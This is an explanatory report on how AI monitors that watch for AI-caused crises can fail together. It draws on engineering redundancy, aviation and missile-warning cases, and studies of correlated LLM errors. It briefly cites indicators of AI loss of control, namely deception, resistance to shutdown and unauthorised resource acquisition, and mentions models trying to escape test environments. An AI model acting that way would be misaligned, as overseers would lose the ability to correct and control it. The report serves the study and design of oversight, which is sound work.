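# Risks of relying on AI systems to monitor for AI-caused crises

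## What AI monitors for AI-caused crises do

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads evidence, such as computer logs or news articles, and reports whether serious harm is occurring or likely. Companies, regulators and international bodies increasingly use monitors to watch for harm that other AI systems cause. Most current monitors run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions about a log file or news article. The watched system is the AI system, or group of systems, whose effects a monitor should detect.

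A monitor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm when there is none. Its operator chooses how much suspicion triggers a report, and a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. When crises are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if a monitor catches 99% of crises and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and a crisis begins on one day in a thousand, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Few people keep responding to alarms that are usually false, so operators put a second filter between the first alarm and the human reader, though this filter can also discard true alarms.

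### What counts as an AI-caused crisis

An AI-caused crisis is serious, fast-spreading harm in which the behaviour or use of AI systems is a main cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses broader terms. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets no minimum size for either, though the OECD has also proposed the terms "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster". Events too small to be crises therefore count as incidents. In November 2026, for example, the OECD's public list, *AIM*, included a case in which someone in Naples used AI tools to forge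 bank transfers and avoid paying municipal fines.

The definition of a crisis excludes a single malfunction because it does not spread. It also excludes disasters that AI helps to manage but did not cause, such as an earthquake after which a city uses AI to route ambulances.

In a hypothetical case, several banks let AI agents pay their customers' bills. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. The banks bought their agents from different vendors, but every vendor built on the same underlying model. One morning, an agent at one bank sends a customer's rent to a stranger's account. This is a malfunction, and the bank can refund the money. The problem has become an AI-caused crisis by the afternoon, when agents at all the banks are misdirecting thousands of payments an hour in the same way, and rents, wages and invoices are going astray across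 the country. Meanwhile, one AI monitor reads the agents' logs inside each bank, another sorts customer complaints, and a third scans the news on a regulator's behalf.

Banks are still cautious about using AI in core financial decisions, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. But the FSB had already named dependence on a few outside providers as a key vulnerability in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). Its 2026 report warns that shared models and data could lead institutions to behave in correlated ways, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For agents that move customers' money, the FSB recommends human approval or a double authorisation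 above a set sum, along with a record of every transaction. Most rent payments would fall below any workable threshold, so no human approves them in the invented case.

### Four kinds of monitor

Some monitors read the activity of a company's own agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs LLM-based monitors over samples of its internal traffic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, the monitors flag suspicious cases, a second stage removes false positives, and researchers review the remaining cases, about 50 a week, by hand. All of this happens after the agents have acted. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster tool, a classifier that flags, in real time, a model's attempts to probe aggressively or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before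 it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Real-time blocking suits dangers that engineers can specify beforehand, whereas monitors that read old transcripts can look for a broader range of problems but are too late to prevent them.

Incident databases draw on news reports. The main example is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which had about 19,349 entries in late November 2026. LLMs sort its events and write its summaries.

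Forecasting systems also search the news for signs of what may happen next. The European Central Bank (ECB) has built an indicator, SPOT, in which LLMs read financial news and rate how severe and how probable various triggers of financial instability are. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* reports that SPOT showed elevated risk ahead of several major geopolitical and economic disruptions. That is encouraging, but SPOT's value also depends on how often it showed elevated risk and nothing followed. The ECB (2026) treats such tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress testing. SPOT covers financial shocks with many causes, and it would pick up the payment crisis only after financial journalists had written about it.

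Financial supervisors have tools for watching the firms they oversee. ECB Watch's *AI Principles* lists the risk scanner Delphi among the AI tools now used by the ECB and the national supervisors that work with it. Delphi looks for early signs of risk in market data and social media, according to the consultancy iason. It could detect a series of angry posts about missing rent even if no one had told it that AI agents were involved. Supervisors are less advanced at monitoring the AI inside banks. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that in October 2025 the FSB found many authorities still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related vulnerabilities.

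### Inside one entry of the OECD monitor

An entry in AIM looks like a short encyclopaedia article, and a reader could easily mistake it for an analyst's work. One entry, titled *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution*, has a two-sentence summary reporting that the United Nations and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, have warned that AI systems are close to being able to improve themselves repeatedly. A paragraph below the summary explains that the event counts as a hazard because the risk is plausible and no harm has yet occurred. Both the summary and the explanation are labelled "AI generated". The entry also has tags for the principles at stake, the industries and people affected, and the types of harm, which here include death.

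The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor (AIM) identifies and classifies events from news coverage. A commercial news platform, Event Registry, groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags each event with concepts. AIM takes in the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small LLM reads the platform's summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger LLM sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the majority label becomes the event's label. If two of an event's three articles look like hazards, for example, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its first label. Another LLM writes the title, summary and tags from the top three articles, which the system picks by each outlet's standing in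 its own country. Finally, the system compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones on file, and an LLM judges whether they belong together.

About ten incidents or hazards a day pass this process according to one figure on the OECD's page, and thirty according to another. By either figure, the models discard at least 97 of every 100 AI-related events. People wrote the definitions and designed the steps, but no step has a person check individual entries, and the OECD states that it does not verify the third-party information. The summary of Pachocki's warning is therefore based on at most three news articles and the model's reading of them. In September 2025 the page named three LLMs for these tasks, all made by OpenAI. The OECD may have replaced them since, but the arrangement shows how easily a company's products can end up classifying warnings about that company.

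Some AIM entries contain mistakes. The summary of one entry from 24 November 2026 is about OpenAI and Anthropic employees who fear that unreleased models are uncontrollable, but the explanation beneath it is about a proposed global standard for limiting the speed of AI progress. AIM's explanations usually refer to "the article", in the singular, so the most likely cause is that the summary and explanation were based on different articles from the same cluster. Another entry from that day, on a London protest against advanced AI, lists real estate as the affected industry. A person reading either entry can quickly spot the mistake, but a chart or automatic alert that uses the labels will include it.

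Even if AIM made no errors, it would measure press coverage rather than harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage over time, some come and go, and others decline. Coverage of a theme may decline because there is less harm or because editors are less interested, and the count alone cannot show which.

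### Why anyone uses AI for this

The most obvious reason to use AI monitors is the volume of material. The news platform behind AIM collects over a million stories a day from 150,000 sources, according to one OECD account. The Asian Banker reports that one large bank runs its fraud detection on infrastructure that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person who spent one minute on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years. No company will pay for that, so without AI, people would usually review only a small sample or nothing.

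Speed matters just as much when the monitored system acts on its own. The FSB points out in its report that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. It concludes that people cannot follow every step in real time, and that another AI agent may sometimes have to help. People would oversee the process at a higher level, setting limits on what agents do and responding to alerts when agents exceed them.

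LLMs also make it easier to monitor news in many languages, though a model may not read them all equally well. The AI Incident Database (2026), a separate public collection of incident reports, describes its editor's searches through Balkan and other south-eastern European news for incidents that earlier work had missed. An editor can cover only so many languages this way. AIM's entries for a single day in November came from Italy, Korea, Greece, France, Romania and Taiwan, among other places.

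### The path of a warning

Intelligence agencies worked on timely warning long before AI. During the Cold War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. They first listed indicators, the things an adversary would probably do before attacking. An indication is evidence that one of those things is happening. Because the list is made in advance, officials can also agree beforehand how to respond to each indication.

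*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the method to situations in which operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what an AI system does. Its seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. It also sets out a scale of warning levels, starting at level 0, where no signs have appeared. At level 1, signs appear only in research or testing. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments, level 4 requires widespread incidents with measurable harm, and level 5 requires a breakdown of control with large-scale harm.

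The scale fits the payment case well, even though that case need not involve any deception or resistance. But a bank looking at its own agents has grounds only for level 2, because the grounds for level 3 are visible only to someone who can see several banks at once. The list of indicators also misses any danger that nobody listed. An LLM can partly make up for this, because its operator can ask it to report anything strange, but officials will have no agreed response to something they did not foresee.

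A warning about the misdirected rents starts with evidence of the event, which has to be judged and then reported to a person who decides what to do. This can fail at the first step, because the fault may leave no visible trace. The agent's log shows a completed payment, just as it would if the payment were correct. Customers complain only once a landlord does. News coverage comes later still, and AIM processes events that are one to four days old. Some harm never reaches the press. According to the AI Incident Database, its record is always a fraction of what happens.

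Suppose the evidence does exist. At each bank, the complaints monitor now has forty messages about missing rent among several thousand about other things, and it may file them as ordinary disputes because forty is an unremarkable number for one bank. If the monitor does flag them, its report can still hide the problem by describing "isolated payment errors" of low severity, which is accurate for each payment but wrong for all of them taken together. The report then goes to an official who has other alerts to read and one drastic remedy available, which is to halt the agents at every bank and stop the legitimate payments too. A careful official would first look for confirmation in what the other monitors have reported.

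The value of that second opinion depends on three kinds of independence. Two monitors have independence of error when one getting a case wrong does not change the odds that the other gets it wrong too. They have independence of evidence when no single cause can corrupt both monitors' sources. A monitor has independence of interest when neither it nor whoever runs it gains from a particular finding.

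In the payment case, all three may be missing. The monitors may run on the same model as the agents and so make the same mistake, taking the wrong account for the right one. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The journalists whose stories feed the news monitor may rely on the banks' own statements. The log monitor belongs to the banks, which would have to refund the money.

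## Why duplicate sensors fail together

Long before AI monitors existed, engineers knew that any single sensor on an aircraft or in a nuclear plant would eventually fail, so they fitted two or three and compared the readings. This redundancy works well against faults that strike one unit at a time, such as a broken wire, but does little against a cause that affects every unit, such as a flood or a calibration error that a technician repeats on each one. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The usual defence is diversity, which means using safeguards that work in different ways. Two smoke alarms with batteries from the same faulty batch may go dead in the same week, but a battery alarm and a mains alarm probably won't.

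### The beta-factor model

Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of failing when someone needs it, so p = 0.01. If two such sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail is p × p, or 0.0001. The beta-factor model corrects this figure for shared causes. It assumes that a share β of each sensor's failures comes from causes that strike both sensors, while the rest strike each sensor separately. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a software vendor's guide, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical shared causes. Both sensors fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail on its own:

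P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each sensor's failures but more than nine in ten of the double failures.

Adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps. Three independent sensors would all fail one time in a million. In the beta-factor model, all three fail about one time in a thousand, because the shared cause disables the third sensor along with the other two. Halving β to 0.05 lowers the chance that two sensors both fail to about 0.0006, which is lower than any number of sensors could achieve with β at 0.1.

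The model is crude because it treats all the units as alike and assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. It also needs a value for β. Engineers usually estimate this from operating records or a standard checklist, and a value from one plant may not suit another. In a review of how engineers use the model, Punnekkat and co-authors say it became the default because IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, considers it.

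### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy works well for hardware that wears out, because two parts rarely wear out in the same hour. Software does not wear out, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes and fails on the same inputs, so a second copy does not protect against them. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically work for software just because it works for hardware.

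In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way around this. Several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that cost was long a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. LLMs have made programs cheap enough that people have started experimenting with many versions of a single specification. How much the method helps depends on whether separately written programs fail independently.

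*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

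Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed in 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

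According to Knight and Leveson, the programs failed together because the programmers had made the same mistakes of reasoning, not because of the specification. Copying is also unlikely, since many of the overlaps were between universities 2,000 miles apart. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Two of the resulting programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half the faults appeared in more than one program. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of work, who had been at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the shared mistakes.

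Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same cases, however. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Voting can still help. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right in all one million cases. But the experiment shows that multiplying the individual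 failure rates together makes a group look much safer than it is, and the error matters most for the groups of two or three programs that engineers can usually afford.

### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how programs written by different people can fail together. Its model assumes a large population of programmers, any of whom could write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programmers whose program would get x wrong, so it measures how difficult x is. The average of θ(x), written p, is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

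Now choose two programmers independently. On a particular input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². The overall chance of a double failure is the average of θ(x)² across all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. It is zero, and the programs fail independently, only if every input is equally hard. In all three rows of the table below, each program fails on 1% of inputs.

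| How the difficulty is spread | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 1% of programmers | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One input in ten defeats 10% of programmers, and the rest defeat none | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One input in a hundred defeats every programmer, and the rest defeat none | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, a second program adds no benefit. Voting can even make errors more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a single program has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote of three has only a 35% chance.

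The payment crisis contains inputs of this kind. A misdirected rent payment looks normal in the agent's log, so a second monitor that reads the same log will miss it too. Similarly, if one bank receives forty complaints, a second reader has no more reason than the first to find them unusual.

Different authors are therefore not enough. The safeguards need to differ in which inputs are hard for them. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that two groups write by different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the covariance is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would, because inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easier for the other. A simple program that compares this month's rent account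 with last month's would catch errors that no monitor could find by reading the agent's log, though it would also raise a false alarm whenever a tenant moved house.

Eckhardt and Lee doubt that a single correlation figure can describe how programs fail together, because their tendency to do so varies with the input. Two monitors might seem nearly independent over a year of routine cases and still both miss the one unusual case that matters.

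### Three kinds of sensor failure in aircraft

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The Airbus A320 measures this angle with three small vanes, and its flight computers use the readings to prevent a stall.

On 27 November 2008 an XL Airways Germany A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water had got into two of them. According to *Information Sheet I* from the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the water froze at cruising altitude and both sensors stopped moving. *Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), which reproduces passages of the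 BEA's final report, gives the stuck readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruising, and they were so similar that the aircraft's monitoring system did not warn the crew.

The third sensor still worked, but the two frozen ones outvoted it in the stall protection system. Near the end of the flight, the crew slowed down to demonstrate that system at about 3,000 feet, although the Airbus manual specifies 14,000 feet for the check. They waited for the computers to intervene, but the frozen readings still matched cruising flight. The stall warning did sound, which is how investigators know the third sensor was working, but the crew then lost control. The sensors were only one of several causes. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two investigators at the bureau, also cites the crew's lack of training for such flights and their improvised changes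 to the plan.

One check did detect the problem. The aircraft calculated its weight in two ways, once from the angle of attack and once from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the two results no longer matched, a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, the crew did not notice it. Comparing two different kinds of evidence had revealed a problem that comparing three identical sensors could not, but the message did not mention the sensors or the stall protection.

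The same fault nearly caused another accident six years later. On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao, and two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, explains the voting in its *Interim Report* (2015). The computers compare each sensor's reading with the average of all three and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from it. They use only the first two sensors as long as both pass this test. On this flight the frozen readings were too high for the aircraft's speed, so the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute later they rejected the third sensor, which was the only one working.

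The captain stopped the descent by pulling back hard on the stick, and had to keep pulling to stay level. The aircraft had automatically sent the readings of all three sensors to technicians on the ground, who suggested some 40 minutes later that the first two might have frozen. The crew switched off one of the affected units, which disabled the faulty protection, and landed safely. People could overrule the vote because they could see the individual readings behind it. The BFU reports that an examination found no contamination or damage that would explain the blockage. Regulators responded with an emergency procedure for pilots, and a later rule from the U.S. Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors.

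Air France Flight 447 shows that detecting a common-cause failure may not be enough. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the three forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA reports that the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby display fell moments later. The flight recorder did not receive data from the right-hand display. This time the readings were inconsistent, so there was no false majority. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the data, as its designers intended. The autopilot then disconnected, and two surprised co-pilots had to fly by hand.

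The displayed speeds agreed again within about a minute, but by then one of the co-pilots had raised the nose and the aircraft was close to a stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) gives the official cause as a sequence of events that began with the blocked probes and included "inappropriate control inputs" by the crew.

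The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped although the stall was getting worse. The aircraft was flying so slowly, and at such a steep angle to the air, that the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and cancelled the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. An AI monitor that discards records that look implausible could similarly go quiet in the worst part of a crisis.

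The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a new automatic system, MCAS, did not use this redundancy and relied on only one sensor at a time. If that sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. Faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The BEA's comments on the official report into the Ethiopian crash describe how an erroneous value from the left sensor set off a stall warning on the captain's side shortly after take-off. MCAS did not use the right sensor, which was working.

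Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and keep MCAS off when they disagree by a wide margin. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but it does not need to, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

### Two kinds of sensor in missile warning

Comparing different kinds of evidence matters most where a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The United States watches for missiles with satellites, which detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and with ground radars, which bounce radio waves off the missiles. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, officers seek confirmation from both kinds of sensor before they treat an attack as real. Cloud or sunlight may cause a false detection by a satellite, but neither is likely to produce a matching false track on a radar.

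On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, and none had detected a launch. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip in a communications device caused command-post displays to show changing numbers of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines before officers found that the sensors had again detected nothing.

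In both cases the sensors worked, and the false information entered the system after them. Having two kinds of sensor helped because officers could check each source separately. It would not have helped if they had looked only at the shared display. A regulator who reads one AI-written summary of several monitors' reports depends on that summary in the same way.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch and then four more, probably because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge the warning before radar could check it, because ground radars cannot detect missiles until they rise above the horizon. He reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The radars later detected nothing.

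Petrov's case shows the risk of waiting for a second kind of evidence, which may arrive only when little time is left to act. All three incidents were false alarms, so they are evidence that confirmation prevents mistaken responses, but not that it leaves enough time to respond to a real attack. If two independent sensors each miss 1% of attacks, a rule that requires both to detect an attack will miss about 2%. The military accepts these risks because launching nuclear weapons by mistake would be catastrophic. A single credible alarm should be enough for a regulator whose first step is to phone a few banks.

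### What safety standards require

The nuclear industry led other industries in turning such lessons into rules. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) set out a detailed framework, which the IAEA adopted in its own procedures in 1992.

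US design criteria for nuclear plants require that no single failure can disable the system that shuts the reactor down. The system's channels must also be independent, which in practice means separate cables, power supplies and often rooms. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed why. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealing material around some cables, and the fire damaged several safety systems whose cables ran close together.

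The criteria also call for diversity wherever practical, both in how the equipment works and in what it measures. A reactor can shut down because its neutron count is too high, its coolant is too hot, or its pressure is wrong, so a fault that corrupts one measurement leaves the others intact. The protection system must also be separate from the system that runs the plant, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Finally, protection systems must fail safely. In many reactors, for example, a loss of power releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the reaction.

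Industrial plants follow IEC 61508, which gives a method for estimating β for a design. Engineers score the physical separation of the units, the differences between them, the complexity of the design, the training of the staff and the control of heat, damp and vibration. A better score gives a lower β. The basic values for sensors run from 1% to 10%, so the 10% in the earlier example is at the pessimistic end. The basic values for the electronics that process the readings run from 0.5% to 5%.

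These rules make engineers look for shared causes and design them out. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers do not leave diversity to chance, whereas N-version programming relies on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. An operator who buys AI monitors from three vendors also relies on chance, unless someone checks which underlying model, training data and news sources each one uses.

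If a bank applied the nuclear rules to its payment agents, it would run the log monitor on a different model from the agents. At least one check would measure something other than the log, such as whether the landlord's account had received the money. An official who received an alert could open the original records from each source. None of this requires new technology, but checking the landlord's account would need the cooperation of the landlord's bank, which may be a competitor.

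### Where AI monitors differ from sensors

Engineers understand fairly well how sensors fail. They can test a probe by spraying it with water and freezing it, and investigators of the Perpignan crash ran that kind of test. A sensor's failure rate also stays fairly stable, so records from thousands of flights can predict how likely it is to fail on the next one. This knowledge has gaps. Electronic Design's *Air France 477 Crash Analysis* quotes the official report on Flight 447, which called the icing of pitot probes "known but misunderstood by the aviation community". But AI monitors have no comparable physics. Nobody can list the conditions under which an LLM will misread a complaint, and a small change of wording may be enough. The operator may also replace the model, and last year's failure rate would then describe a monitor that is no longer in use.

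AI monitors are therefore more like the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment than like vanes and probes, because their errors depend on the input. Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, and those measurements are a better guide to how often monitors will fail together than a β from a factory checklist. The comparison with the programs is still imperfect, because each program had to meet an exact specification and researchers could check its answers against a reference program. No such specification exists for what counts as an early sign of a crisis, and experts may disagree about a case even afterwards.

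The safe response to a disagreement between two safeguards also differs between systems. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Stopping the trains causes delays but is safe. Halting every bank's payment agents would itself cause harm, so an operator cannot stop them at every disagreement. The disagreement has to go to a person, as it did on Flight 447, and that person needs time and practice to deal with it.

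AI monitors have some advantages over aircraft sensors. An operator can replay the same day's logs to ten monitors, or to one monitor a thousand times, and can ask each to point to the records behind its conclusion. Aircraft designers can't get an explanation from a frozen vane, and they can't crash aircraft repeatedly to measure how often the sensors fail together.

Testing on this scale is necessary because real crises are too rare to reveal how often monitors fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of crises. They would both miss the same crisis about once in a thousand crises if β is 0.1, and about once in ten thousand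 if they fail independently. If a crisis begins on one day in a thousand, a thousand crises would take about 2,700 years, and even then, telling the two cases apart would depend on a single event. Staged incidents can supply far more cases, but only of the kinds of crisis that someone has thought to stage.

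## Blind spots that AI monitors share with one another

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A regulator who buys monitors from three vendors may therefore have fewer than three independent opinions, even if the vendors have never worked together. Researchers have measured how much these errors overlap, mostly on exam questions and short factual claims, where someone already knows the right answer.

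### Phi and the effective number of monitors

The usual measure is phi (φ), a number from -1 to 1 for how far two systems err on the same cases. A phi of 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases, and a phi of 0 means that their errors have no linear association. For two monitors with the same error rate p:

φ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the excess of double errors over what independent monitors would produce, and the denominator is the largest that excess could be. If two monitors are each wrong on 30% of cases, both are wrong on 9% of cases when their errors are independent and on about 17% when phi is 0.39. When errors are rare, phi is almost the same as the β of the beta-factor model, and a phi of 0.39 would be nearly four times the worst basic value that IEC 61508 gives for sensors.

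Phi also shows how many independent monitors a group is worth. Averaging the verdicts of k independent monitors divides the variance of their error by k. If every pair has a correlation of φ, averaging only multiplies the variance by (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The effective number of monitors is the number of independent ones that would do equally well:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine monitors at a φ of 0.39, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 here, so even a hundred monitors would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent ones. Statisticians developed the formula for surveys, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. It treats all pairs as equally correlated and describes averages, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a whole group will miss the same crisis.

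### Nine judges from seven companies

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Developers often use panels of LLMs to judge other models' answers, and Kohli wanted to know how much information a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

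Each of the nine AI judges was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs, and together they provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models also tended to label pairs as contradictions when people did not, which accounted for about half of their errors on those 51 pairs. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

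The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges of the same quality reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an operator would need a set of cases with known answers to identify the best judge.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation (phi) was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine had been worth. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, and asking the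 judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.46.

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation between their errors (phi) of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred human labels for each pair, so a panel is not the same ten people from one pair to the next. The humans also had an advantage, because their own majority defined the right answer.

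### Hundreds of models, and many copies of one

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in over 350 models, a much larger sample than the nine judges. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

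Random picking is a weak baseline, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and human students would also cluster on those. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a regulator would have gained almost no diversity by using both. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

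Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so they all repeat its mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated this in a job market where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected had little chance with the others. Similarly, if one AI monitor wrongly dismisses a warning sign, the others are likely to dismiss it too.

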